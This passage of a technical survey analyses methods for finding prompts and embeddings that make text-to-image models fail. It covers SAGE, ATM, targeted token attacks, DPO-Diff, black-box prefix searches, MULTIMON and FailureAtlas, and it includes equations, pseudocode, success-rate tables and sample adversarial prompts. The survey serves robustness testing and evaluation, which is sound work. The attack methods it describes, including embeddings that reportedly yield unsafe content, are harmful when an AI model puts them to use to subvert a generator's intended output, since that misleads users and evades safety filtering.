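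It's hard to call a similarity of 0.742 a slight change, though. It corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, and the average of 0.698 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 corresponds to about 46. Readers need a comparison with ordinary prompts to judge the size of the change. "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a car" differ by only one word, so their similarity, which Liu and colleagues don't give, could easily be higher than 0.742. In that case, adding the vector would be a larger change than replacing "cat" with "car".

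The value for DeepFloyd, 0.610, is even harder to interpret. A vector made for DeepFloyd's T5 encoder can't go into CLIP, so the value can't be an ordinary CLIP similarity between two texts. The paper doesn't explain how it was calculated.

*Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) introduces a more direct measure, the Semantic Shift Rate, which is based on the generated pictures. It uses CLIP to compare pictures from the original and altered prompts with the target meaning. CLIP has its own blind spots, but this measure would at least detect that the cat has become a car.

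### One vector, many prompts

Some of the vectors also work outside the prompt that Liu and colleagues used to find them. In one example, a vector makes the model draw its target object whether the prompt names a cat or something else, and with or without the "A photo of a" template. They call these vectors universal token embeddings. They report that longer additions, such as vectors that fill three token slots, can easily produce any class of object. Some of the embeddings also produced unsafe content.

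The pictures are enough to show that such vectors exist, but not how universal they are. The success rates in the table are for searches on individual prompts, and Liu and colleagues don't give a rate for a single vector across a large set of new prompts. They also don't compare targets, so it isn't clear whether a car is easier to impose than, say, a violin.

Still, the transfer between prompts suggests that the added embedding carries the target strongly enough to override whatever else is in the prompt. If it only cancelled some peculiarity of the word "cat", we wouldn't expect it to work on many other objects, as it appears to in the examples.

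### Before or after the text encoder?

Whether the text encoder contributes to the failure depends on where the vector [x] enters. "Token embedding" usually means a token's vector before the encoder processes it. If [x] enters there, the encoder processes it together with "A photo of a cat" and helps produce the failure. If [x] joins the encoder's output, the encoder never processes it, so the failure comes from the image generator alone.

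The SAGE paper's description suggests that the added token embedding joins the text encoder's output. Liu and colleagues define the token embedding as what the encoder produces from a prompt, and they write that it conditions every denoising step, as the encoder's output does. Their pseudocode for the related search over words is more explicit, since it runs the prompt through the CLIP text encoder and then attaches the free vectors to the result.

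The similarity scores suggest otherwise. CLIP represents a whole text with one vector, taken from the encoder's output at the end-of-prompt marker. Attaching [x] to the encoder's output would not change that vector, so the similarity would be exactly 1. The scores are well below 1, so Liu and colleagues either added [x] before the encoder or measured similarity another way, such as by averaging the vectors of all the tokens. The DeepFloyd value already suggests that they didn't use the standard measure.

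The embedding is probably added at the text encoder's output, because the definition and the pseudocode agree on this. If so, the experiment shows that an extreme text vector can override the rest of the prompt during image generation. It doesn't show a fault in the encoder, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the representation of language isn't robust. The similar success rates on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd fit this reading, since the two models have very different text encoders.

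Even if [x] were added before the encoder, the vector for "cat" would not change, because CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right and each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Adding [x] at the end could change its own output vector and those of the end marker and the padding that fills the remaining slots. Stable Diffusion pads prompts to 77 tokens, so for a prompt this short, most of the vectors that reach the image generator come after [x]. The added embedding could then override the prompt by influencing about 70 output vectors, rather than through a single vector taking all the attention.

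To separate these cases, a tester could insert [x] before the encoder, record the output, and then restore the original vectors at one group of positions at a time. If the cat came back only after the tester restored the padding vectors, the encoder would have helped spread the effect.

Users cannot type the vector, wherever it enters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors they find are usually far from the embeddings of real words.

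### Searching real tokens instead

Other researchers restrict the search to tokens from the model's vocabulary, so that the result is a prompt someone could type. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) chooses these tokens using gradients of the CLIP similarity between text and image. *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models* (Maus, Chao and colleagues, 2023) searches for short additions to a prompt without access to the model's weights.

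Liu and colleagues object that both methods produce gibberish. A token can be a fragment of a word, so a string of real tokens may still form an invented word. Gibberish matters less when it is added to a meaningful prompt than when it makes up the whole prompt, because a picture for "A photo of a cat Napatree" should still contain a cat.

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, avoid gibberish by allowing only English tokens. They also exclude tokens from the ten words most closely related to the target, so a search for pizza can't simply add "pizza". They identify those words with Word2Vec, an older model that places words with similar meanings near one another.

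Their method keeps a free vector for each added token but never feeds it to the model. At each step the program does the following:

- It finds the real token whose embedding is closest to each free vector.
- It runs those real tokens through the text encoder with the rest of the prompt.
- It compares the resulting text vector with CLIP's vectors for ten reference pictures of the target.
- It uses the gradient to move the free vectors, which may change which real tokens are closest.

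Every score therefore comes from a prompt that a user could type. The additions go through the text encoder, so these results do involve it. Stable Diffusion makes the reference pictures before the search and tests the finished prompts afterwards, but the search itself uses only CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, such as "An orange is rolling off the kitchen counter", and ten targets, including a panda, a tractor and a zombie. They generated ten pictures for each of the 1,000 combinations of prompt and target, and used a CLIP classifier to label them.

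| Added tokens | Target in at least one of ten pictures | Target on average, all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 17.9% |

One real token rarely overrides the rest of the prompt. With five, the search produced the target in at least one of ten pictures for about a third of the combinations. In those cases, typically about half of the pictures showed the target, far below the 80% that Liu and colleagues require.

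Several differences besides the restriction to real tokens contribute to the gap with SAGE's 87.5%. Zhang and colleagues require a particular object to appear, while most of SAGE's runs only require the original one to disappear. Zhang and colleagues also ban the obvious words and don't use the image generator's gradients. Running SAGE's embedding search and then replacing each vector with the nearest real token would test the restriction better, because everything else would stay the same.

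Zhang and colleagues' successes also may not all be failures of the model. They turned "A green mamba slithers silently through the dense jungle" into a warplane by adding "spitfire", the name of a British fighter from the Second World War. For tractors their search found "deere", from the manufacturer John Deere, and for a cock it found "pollo", Spanish for chicken. A plane is a correct response to the word "spitfire". The mistake, if there is one, is leaving out the snake, and the success rate doesn't measure that directly because it only requires the classifier to label the image as the target.

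In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues searched for five tokens that would change the style of the picture, for example to a watercolour, and checked whether the classifier still recognised the original object. It did for 93.2% of pictures from the unchanged prompts, but for only 71.4% when the search did nothing to protect the object. Adding a term to the objective that kept the object's part of the text vector in place raised this to 87.8%, but lowered the share of combinations with at least one picture in the target style from 66.5% to 28.3%. The unchanged prompts gave the target style at least once in 17.5% of cases.

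Text similarity also predicts the image better for these prompts than for SAGE's vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that, with one added token, 60.0% of the prompts that CLIP's text encoder classified as the target produced the target at least once, compared with 4.8% of all prompts. When real tokens change the picture, then, CLIP's summary of the prompt has often changed too. In the cat-to-car example, the summary stayed closer to the cat, which is further reason to suspect that SAGE's vector acts on the image generator without going through the encoder.

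Zhang and colleagues also examined the cross-attention maps for about 50 successful prompts with one added token. In 83.6% of cases, they could recognise the object in the final picture from a map in the first denoising step. This fits the idea that the added token dominates the cross-attention early, before the picture has taken shape. However, the people looking at the maps may have known which object to expect, which would make a blurred outline easier to recognise.

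More recent work has returned to continuous vectors. In *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, Du, Liu and Zhou optimize text embeddings directly but account for how embeddings of real text are distributed. This addresses a weakness of SAGE's vector, which only has to stay within a numerical range and can otherwise be unlike anything the image generator was trained on.

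## How do gradients guide a search through ordinary wording?

A gradient shows how to adjust numbers, but someone typing a prompt can only choose words. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to choose a handful of added tokens, without requiring the result to read like a natural sentence. SAGE and ATM (a gradient-based search from 2023) look for prompts that a person might write, such as "A photo of a cat tracking bears".

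### Why words resist gradient search

Before the text encoder processes a prompt, software looks up each token's vector by its position in the vocabulary. A gradient can't be computed with respect to this position, because there are no positions between one entry and the next.

A search that changes the vectors instead, as SAGE does with its added embedding, will almost always stop at a vector that doesn't belong to any word. Replacing that vector with the nearest real word may not have the same effect. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), a study of language models, reports that for any chosen text, there is a set of vectors whose nearest words are that text but which makes the model perform some other task well.

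There are too many possible wordings to try them all. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{47}$ ways to add ten of them to a prompt.

Memory is a further obstacle, because the gradient has to pass back from the finished picture through the denoising steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, put the cost for all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1 at about 750 GB, while the large graphics cards used for SAGE's heaviest experiments have 80 GB. They avoid most of this cost by running the early steps without keeping the information needed for a gradient. They keep it for only $K$ steps, after which they estimate the finished picture directly from the half-denoised one:

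$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_s - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_s, s)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}$$

Here $s$ is the step at which they stop. The formula is the rule for mixing a picture with noise, solved for the picture. They found that $K = 1$ gives a useful gradient, so the program goes back through the network only once. SAGE's prompt search takes the same shortcut as its embedding search, using the gradient from a step near the end.

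### SAGE: find a harmful vector, then the nearest word

SAGE builds its prompt one word at a time. A language model, LLaMA 7B, first generates at least 100 possible next words. SAGE then searches for a vector that removes the key object from the picture while staying close to one of those words, and adds the closest word to the prompt.

Let $p$ be the prompt so far and $E(p)$ its text vectors. The candidates have vectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$. The program optimises two free vectors, $x$ for the next word and $y$ for the word after it, by lowering

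$$L(x, y) = S\big(G([E(p), x, y], z)\big) - \lambda \cos(x, e_n), \qquad n = \arg\max_i \cos(x, e_i)$$

$S$ is again the classifiers' summed probability for the key object, $z$ is the initial noise, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first term falls as the object disappears. The second falls as $x$ gets closer to its nearest candidate. In full, the procedure is:

```
p ← "A photo of a cat"
repeat up to 10 times, or until the sentence is complete:
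    candidates ← at least 100 next words from LLaMA, given p
    e_1 ... e_k ← vectors of the candidates
    z ← fresh initial noise
    x, y ← random vectors within the range of e_1 ... e_k
    repeat up to 100 times:
        n ← the candidate with the largest cos(x, e_n)
        generate a picture from E(p), x, y and z
        compute L and take a signed-gradient step that lowers it
    p ← p followed by the candidate with the largest cos(x, e_i)
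```

Liu and colleagues describe selecting the candidate closest to $x$, but the published pseudocode picks the one with the *smallest* cosine similarity, which would be the least like $x$. The version above therefore uses the largest.

The second vector, $y$, lets the search look one word ahead. A verb such as "tracking" may do little harm on its own but make the prompt much easier to break with the next word. Liu and colleagues found that optimising both vectors worked better than optimising $x$ alone, though they give no figures for the difference. The program discards $y$ once it has chosen a word. Since $y$ need not match a real word, the look-ahead is optimistic, and LLaMA may not propose any word that does as much damage.

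The second term, which pulls $x$ towards real words, is fairly weak. It can vary by only 0.2, while the first term can vary by as much as 4 with four classifiers. The steps are also large, at up to 0.05 each, fifty times the size used for the added embedding, so $x$ can cross its whole permitted range of -2.5 to 2.5 in 100 steps. It could end up some distance from any candidate word, and replacing it with the nearest one would then lose some of the adversarial effect. The search can recover because it starts again from the real prompt after choosing each word. The finished prompt consists of words and goes through the text encoder like any other.

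SAGE found the prompt "A photo of a cat tracking bears". A run could have produced it as follows, though the steps and numbers here are invented for illustration. LLaMA's candidates after "A photo of a cat" include "sleeping", "on", "wearing" and "tracking". With random values for $x$ and $y$, the picture still shows a cat and $S$ is 3.4. After 100 steps, the cat has almost disappeared and $S$ is 0.6. The cosine between $x$ and "tracking" is 0.52, ahead of "wearing" at 0.47, so the program appends "tracking". LLaMA's next candidates include "down", "a" and "bears". The program repeats the search with new noise and appends "bears", which is now the nearest candidate.

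LLaMA's suggestions keep the sentence readable and cut the options from tens of thousands of words to about a hundred. They also prevent SAGE from finding failures that depend on words to which LLaMA assigns a low probability.

### How much the gradient helps

Liu and colleagues compare SAGE with a greedy search that uses the same kind of suggestions but no gradient. For each position, the greedy search tries all 100 of LLaMA's words and keeps the one that gives the lowest score from a ViT classifier. These are the results according to people:

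| Model | Search | Search success rate, SSR(H) | Failure generation rate, FGR(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Greedy | 6.4% | 29.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Greedy | 3.5% | 18.7% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 70.7% | 76.4% |

Chance can't explain such a gap, given 512 runs for each type of search. If the greedy search makes one picture per candidate, each method makes about 100 pictures for every word it adds, so the number of pictures can't explain the gap either.

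Noise can easily mislead the greedy search. A few of its 100 pictures will often fail by chance, and the search may choose the word used in one of them even though that word is no worse than the rest. SAGE also uses a single noise sample for each word, so it could have tuned its prompts to that sample. However, its successful prompts fail on average in two-thirds of pictures with fresh noise, so the wording must account for many of the failures.

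The comparison still doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. The greedy search chooses words with one ViT, whereas SAGE uses the full set of classifiers, including the edge classifier that more than doubled the true failures it found. The greedy search also picks each word without considering the next. A better control would give it SAGE's classifiers and let it try pairs of words. SAGE would probably still do better, but it isn't clear by how much.

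Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-2 and T5 in place of LLaMA, with 256 runs for each.

| Source of suggestions | SSR(H), ignoring whether the prompt is valid | SSR(H), valid prompts only | FGR(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 58.6% | 56.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-2 | 60.5% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| T5 | 57.4% | 49.2% | 59.4% |

The three language models are equally good at finding prompts that fail, but they differ in how often people can make sense of those prompts. People rejected about a fifth of GPT-2's apparent successes as invalid prompts, compared with about 4% of LLaMA's. With 256 runs, each success rate has a margin of error of about six points, so LLaMA's lead in the third column is suggestive at best. Asking for more candidates also produces more invalid prompts, because the language model has to go further down its list.

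Removing the template opening "A photo of a" from prompts leads to more failures. When Liu and colleagues let SAGE write prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from scratch, without the template, its success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.2%, and the average failure rate of successful prompts rose from 67.5% to 77.1%. Part of this gain may come from having more sentences to choose from. They also deleted the opening from five prompts they had already found, and people then marked 2 to 13 percentage points more of the pictures as failures. Liu and colleagues had chosen the template because models often handle it well, which fits both results.

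### ATM: a probability for every word

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) handles the discreteness of words differently. Its method, ATM, gives every word in the vocabulary a score at each position to be changed. The gradient adjusts these scores, which determine how likely the program is to choose each word.

Drawing one word at random would block the gradient again, so the program uses a relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax. It feeds the model a weighted mixture of word vectors, in which one word can have nearly all the weight. For scores $\omega_i$, the weight of word $i$ is

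$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_i + g_i)/\eta\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_j + g_j)/\eta\big)}$$

and the model receives $\sum_i w_i e_i$, where $e_i$ is now the vector that the vocabulary stores for word $i$. The numbers $g_i$ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, which one can make by taking $-\log(-\log u)$ of a random $u$ between 0 and 1. They let words with lower scores win occasionally, so the search doesn't settle on an early favourite. The temperature $\eta$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. Here is one draw for an imaginary vocabulary of three words:

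| Word | Score $\omega$ | Noise $g$ | Sum | Weight at $\eta = 1$ | Weight at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feather | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 38.7% | 1.8% |
| river | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 57.8% | 98.2% |
| hat | 0.0 | -0.3 | -0.3 | 3.5% | 0.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model receives a blend of "river" and "feather" that no one could type. At 0.1, it receives almost exactly "river". Over many draws, "feather" has the highest sum 66.5% of the time, "river" 24.5% and "hat" 9.0%, whatever the temperature. An ordinary softmax gives the three scores these same probabilities.

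At a low temperature, one word can have nearly all the weight. A small change to the scores then barely alters the mixture, so most draws give the search little information about which other words might work better.

The easiest way to stop a model from drawing a salmon would be to delete the word "salmon". ATM prevents this with a mask, a list of zeros and ones with a zero at the position of the key noun. The program restores the original word wherever the mask is zero, but it can replace other words or add new ones at the end.

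A CLIP classifier then scores the picture $I$ for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If $h_i(I)$ is the score for category $i$ and $y$ is the category named in the prompt, the margin loss is

$$\ell(I) = \max\Big(0,\; h_y(I) - \max_{i \neq y} h_i(I) + \kappa\Big)$$

Suppose "silver salmon" scores 28, the best other category scores 25, and $\kappa$ is 5. The loss is $28 - 25 + 5 = 8$, and it reaches zero only when another category outscores "silver salmon" by 5. Beyond that point, making the picture even less like a salmon doesn't reduce the loss further.

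Two more terms are supposed to keep the prompt natural and close to the original. For fluency, a language model predicts which word should come next at each position, and the loss rises when ATM's distribution puts weight on words that it considers unlikely:

$$F = -\sum_k \sum_j w_{k,j} \log P(j \mid c'_1, \dots, c'_{k-1})$$

Here $c'_k$ is the word at position $k$ of the edited prompt. For similarity, Du and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares the vectors that the language model gives to the words of the original prompt $c$ and the edited prompt $c'$:

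$$B(c, c') = \sum_i a_i \max_j\, v_i^\top v'_j$$

Each original word finds its closest match in the new prompt, and the weights $a_i$, which add up to one, make rare words count for more. The whole objective, to be minimised over the scores $\omega$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(I)] + \lambda_1 F + \lambda_2\,(1 - B)$$

The average is over random noise and random choices of words. The paper prints "max" in front of the margin loss, but maximizing it would reward correct pictures. Its pseudocode lowers the loss, as here. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) had already combined the same components to attack models that process text. It presents the ability to include such constraints as an advantage over simple word swapping.

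As written, though, the similarity term can matter only when ATM replaces words, not when it just adds them at the end. In "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather", every word of "A photo of a silver salmon" is still there, and its vector is unchanged because the language model processes text from left to right. Each of those words matches itself perfectly, so $B$ is 1 whether the addition is "and a feather" or "and a burning warehouse".

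After learning the scores for a prompt, ATM samples edited prompts from them, generates an image from each and saves every prompt whose image CLIP assigns to the wrong category.

### What a 91.1% success rate means

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du and colleagues ran ATM on Stable Diffusion with two prompts for each ImageNet category. The short prompt was "A photo of" followed by the category's name. ChatGPT wrote the long one, and people checked it. They also tested random edits for comparison.

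| Prompts | Random edits | ATM | Mean text similarity, ATM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% | 0.723 |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% | 0.836 |

The main evidence for using the gradient comes from the long prompts, where it almost doubles the success rate. On the short prompts, random edits already succeed for about 792 of the 1,000 categories, and the learned scores and constraints together add roughly 119.

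Random edits pass this test four times out of five, so it is a weak test. Stable Diffusion may be so fragile that an extra word usually ruins a short prompt, but CLIP may also be rejecting good pictures. Du and colleagues don't report the failure rate for unchanged prompts, which would help separate these explanations. That rate is unlikely to be close to zero, because ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds and CLIP has to identify the right one.

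Repeated attempts could inflate the rate further. A prompt needs only one misclassified picture to enter ATM's collection. If one saved prompt counts as success for a category, ten independent attempts, each with a 14.5% chance of producing a misclassified picture, would give a success rate of 79%. With a hundred attempts, a 1.6% chance would be enough. SAGE sets a minimum failure rate for each finished prompt, so its 59.8% is harder to obtain than ATM's 91.1%.

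CLIP is also an awkward choice of classifier because it both guides the search and determines, with no human check, whether an image counts as a failure. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP too. If that encoder confuses two meanings of a word, the generator may draw the wrong one, and a classifier with the same confusion may accept the image. This would hide real failures, while the search would create false ones by favoring images that the classifier gets wrong. The failure count could therefore be too high or too low, and only a human check like SAGE's would show which.

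### Does the edited prompt still ask for the same picture?

The mask keeps the word "salmon" in the prompt, but the other words can change what a correct picture looks like. For example, a correct picture for ATM's prompt "A photo of a howler monkey and a snake" contains both animals. CLIP assigns each picture only one category, and ImageNet has many kinds of snake, so a correct picture with a large snake and a small monkey may count as a success for ATM. The same prompt can also produce real failures, such as a monkey with a snake for a tail, but the success rate doesn't distinguish these from correct pictures.

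Added words can also change the meaning of the noun. "A photo of a bat" could reasonably produce an animal or a piece of sports equipment. For "A photo of a bat and a ball", most people would expect the equipment. Du and colleagues count the disappearance of the animal as a successful attack based on a word with two meanings, but Stable Diffusion's output matches how an English speaker would read the prompt.

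Du and colleagues also use text similarity to test their two constraints, but it doesn't solve this problem. Swapping the colours of two objects can change an embedding only slightly, while adding harmless detail can change it a lot.

The question mostly doesn't apply to SAGE, which doesn't claim to preserve the original request. "A photo of a cat tracking bears" is a new prompt, and people judge its pictures against the new wording. The classifiers still require the key object to appear, which isn't always right. For "A photo of a cat paw", a close-up without the rest of the cat would be correct. Human evaluators should catch such cases if they know what to expect. But one of SAGE's prompts describes "karbois" as a traditional dance of the Khasi people, and few evaluators would probably know what that dance should look like.

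Wang and colleagues try to keep the request the same by allowing only synonyms. Their method, DPO-Diff, uses GPT-4 to generate at most five substitutes for each word in a prompt. Since each word can also stay unchanged, a ten-word prompt has up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions. The program learns a Gumbel-Softmax distribution over the substitutes at a temperature of 1, so the gradient search works with blends of words. It then draws real prompts from the distribution and improves them with an evolutionary search, which recombines and mutates the best ones. Because GPT-4 sometimes suggests a word that isn't a synonym, the program rejects any version whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less to the original's.

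They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 300 prompts that the model handled well, drawn equally from a collection of users' prompts, COCO captions and ChatGPT. They measured the mismatch between the picture and the original prompt with a CLIP loss, which is usually between 0.75 and 0.85. The search raised the average loss from 0.77 to 0.94 on the COCO captions and from 0.76 to 0.86 on the users' prompts. For comparison, prompts they had chosen because the model handled them badly averaged 0.84 to 0.87.

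People judged 44% of the attacks successful. This is less than half of ATM's rate on short prompts, but it is more convincing evidence of a weakness in the model because people made the judgement and the edits were much milder. However, the 44% doesn't estimate how often a prompt fails. Wang and colleagues used two seeds per prompt, and a search that keeps the worst of many versions will favour those that happen to produce bad images with those seeds. Generating 100 new images for each final prompt, as in SAGE, would show how many of the successful attacks also work with other seeds.

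Replacing a word with a synonym can also change a prompt's meaning. "Crane" and "hoist" can mean the same thing on a building site, but in a sentence about a lake, "crane" probably means the bird. In a long prompt, one such swap may still leave the similarity between the two sentence embeddings above the 0.9 threshold. A more direct check would be to show people both prompts without any pictures and ask whether the same picture could satisfy both.

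DPO-Diff also tests the gradient's effect more cleanly than SAGE's comparison with greedy search, because Wang and colleagues changed the search method while keeping the objective and possible words the same. On 30 prompts with four seeds each, gradient search did better than evolutionary search when both could generate only a few pictures, but it stopped improving sooner. Gradient search followed by evolutionary search worked best. Evolutionary search alone, which needs only the model's pictures, still gave decent results when it could generate enough of them.

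## How can failing prompts be found without gradients from the image generator?

DPO-Diff's evolutionary search needs only finished images, which are all that testers can get from closed generators such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Even when the weights are public, passing gradients back through the generator takes a lot of memory, and it is impossible if the judge outputs only text.

A search that uses only the generated pictures can require a great many of them. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023; a revised version of *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*) searches for four tokens to put in front of a prompt. Its program works with four vectors of 768 numbers each and replaces each vector with the nearest permitted token before generating a picture. One search method changes about a tenth of the numbers at random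 and keeps the change if the score improves. Another fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose promising candidates near the best prompt.

One of Maus and colleagues' nonsense prefixes, which begins "turbo lhaff", makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 consistently draw dogs when added to "a picture of a mountain". They allow up to 10,000 prompts per search, which would mean generating up to 50,000 pictures at five per prompt.

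Running the text encoder takes much less computation than generating images, so a tester can avoid most of the computation by searching for prompts with the encoder alone and generating images only at the end. This finds only failures that show up in the text vectors, and the tester needs the model's encoder or a similar one.

### MULTIMON: sentences that CLIP confuses

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) look for sentences that differ in meaning but have nearly the same CLIP vector. If the image generator receives nearly the same vector for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", it will probably draw the same table for both, and at least one picture will be wrong. MetaLogic does the reverse, comparing pictures from prompts that mean the same thing.

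Their system, MULTIMON, works in three stages. It starts by scraping pairs of sentences from two collections: captions from COCO and sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether language models understand how sentences relate. COCO supplied 616,767 sentences, which make about 190 billion possible pairs. For sentences $a$ and $b$, the program computes two similarities:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}} = \cos\big(c(a), c(b)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ref}} = \cos\big(r(a), r(b)\big)$$

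Here $c$ is CLIP's text encoder and $r$ is DistilRoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. The program doesn't generate any images. It discards pairs with $s_{\text{ref}}$ above 0.7, because the two texts may mean the same thing. From the rest, it keeps the 150 pairs with the highest $s_{\text{CLIP}}$.

In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the 150 pairs and describes the general types of error it sees in them. In the third, it receives one of these descriptions and writes new pairs to fit, 82 for each type. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. GPT-4 proposed 14 types:

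| Type of failure | What CLIP may confuse | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Something happening and not happening | 100% |
| Quantifiers | Many apples and few apples | 98.7% |
| Time | Opening a present and being about to open it | 96.2% |
| Roles | A man teaching a woman and the reverse | 91.5% |
| Absence | A landscape with and without a river | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | A cat on top of a car and underneath it | 89.6% |
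| Subtle differences | A slightly annoyed person and a furious one | 86.6% |
| Numbers | Two children and four children | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | Words with similar but distinct meanings | 65.9% |
| Intensity | Light rain and a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | A man and a woman | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | A car driving and a car parked | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Different colours or sizes | 35.3% |
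| Homonyms | Two meanings of one word | 1.2% |

Some of these failures were already known. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on training image generators, cites earlier work that found CLIP's text encoder often behaves as a "bag of words", representing which words occur but not their order. That would explain why the encoder confuses a man teaching a woman with a woman teaching a man.

The 14 types are best treated as GPT-4's hypotheses, some of which the test supports better than others. Only one of the 82 homonym pairs succeeded, but that may be partly because the pairs were poorly written, since 51.1% succeeded when Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote them from the same description. The difference is even larger for quantifiers, where almost all of GPT-4's pairs succeeded and all of GPT-3.5's failed. A success rate therefore depends on both CLIP and how well the language model writes pairs.

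GPT-4 needed the scraped pairs to find most of the 14 types. When Tong and colleagues left the pairs out, it named only two, homonyms and subtle differences, with an average success rate of 29.3%. MULTIMON therefore also depends on the sentences it starts with. Errors about time came up only with COCO, and errors about numbers only with SNLI.

A tester can direct the search by asking for pairs about a particular subject. When the subject was self-driving cars, 74.6% of the new pairs succeeded, including "Autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign" and "Autonomous vehicle ignoring a stop sign".

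*FineGRAIN* (2025) analysed users' complaints, sorted them into 27 types of failure and used 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each type. This method finds problems that users have noticed, whereas MULTIMON can find confusions that no one has complained about, including some that may never matter to anyone.

### Do the pictures fail too?

A high CLIP similarity doesn't guarantee a bad picture, because Stable Diffusion receives more than the condensed vector that MULTIMON compares. Tong and colleagues therefore generated pictures for 100 of MULTIMON's pairs and 100 baseline pairs. They made the baseline pairs by giving the language model random pairs of COCO captions instead of pairs that CLIP confuses, and left the other stages unchanged.

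For each pair, the researchers picked one of four systems at random: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL or Midjourney 5.1. Two of the researchers looked at each picture without knowing which method had produced it. They saw both prompts and said whether the picture matched one, the other or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its two pictures didn't match its own prompt.

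By this measure, 80.0% of MULTIMON's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline pairs. With 100 pairs each, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The share of individual pictures that were wrong could be lower. If exactly one picture was wrong in every failed pair, that share was 40% for MULTIMON. If the two pictures in a pair fail independently, it was about 55% for MULTIMON and 11% for the baseline.

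In some pairs, the same picture can also be correct for both prompts. For example, a photograph of a wind turbine at rest can look just like one of a turbine in motion. The researchers marked about 9% of MULTIMON's pairs as describing the same images. Even if all of those had counted as failures, 78% of the other pairs would still have failed, so the marked pairs have little effect on the failure rate.

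The baseline is a bigger problem. One of its pairs was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". These scenes are so different that a picture could have several mistakes and still clearly match its own prompt. The prompts in a MULTIMON pair often differ by a single detail, and a picture without that detail fails. A better baseline would use pairs that also differ in one detail but have low CLIP similarity. If those pairs failed much less often than MULTIMON's, it would show that CLIP's confusion, and not just the difficulty of the details, leads to the failures.

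The 0.88 threshold also comes from these pictures. Failures became more common as CLIP similarity rose, with a jump at 0.88, where about 65% of pairs failed. The success rates in the table above give the share of pairs that pass this threshold, so the 100% for negation doesn't mean every picture for a negated prompt is wrong.

Tong and colleagues then tried systems that don't use CLIP's text encoder in the same way. They took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper, such as "an empty glass" and "a woman proposing to a man". They judged that 70.8% of the results from DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and 69.3% of those from DALL-E 3 were failures. The rates for MULTIMON's prompts in general are probably lower, because prompts in a paper's figures tend to be its best examples.

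When run again with T5 in place of CLIP, MULTIMON produced eight types of failure, with an average success rate of 77.3%. Two of these, confusion over pronouns and over the time of day, didn't appear with CLIP. In the paper's examples, prompts of these two types failed on DeepFloyd but worked on SDXL.

### FailureAtlas: objects, attributes and a search tree

MULTIMON can miss failed pictures whose prompts have distinct vectors. FailureAtlas (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks the pictures directly and needs no access to the model's internals. It looks for error slices, which are groups of prompts that share a simple description, such as one object with one attribute, and whose failure rate exceeds a set threshold.

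Chen and colleagues built a vocabulary of 758 entities, such as screwdrivers and goldfish, and 437 attributes, including colours, materials, actions and weather. They generated the initial terms with a language model and added more from COCO captions and T2I-CompBench. The vocabulary leaves out proper names, so it has "tower" but not "Eiffel Tower". It covers about 90% of the entities and attributes in four existing benchmarks, though the added terms came from two of those benchmarks.

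The search tree begins with entities alone. Its second layer adds one attribute to each, and its third layer adds two. A language model excludes implausible combinations, and a prompt can't contain two attributes of the same kind, such as "big" and "small". That leaves about 7.36 million possible nodes, each with its own prompt.

For every node it tests, the program does the following:

- It fills in a template, and a language model corrects the grammar.
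- It generates 25 pictures from the prompt.
- Qwen2-VL-72B, a vision-language model, answers a multiple-choice question about the entity and one about each attribute.
- If fewer than 80% of all the answers match the prompt, the node counts as an error slice.

The wrong options in each question come from the same category as the right one. The judge can also choose "Others" or say that it can't answer, for example because the object is too distorted.

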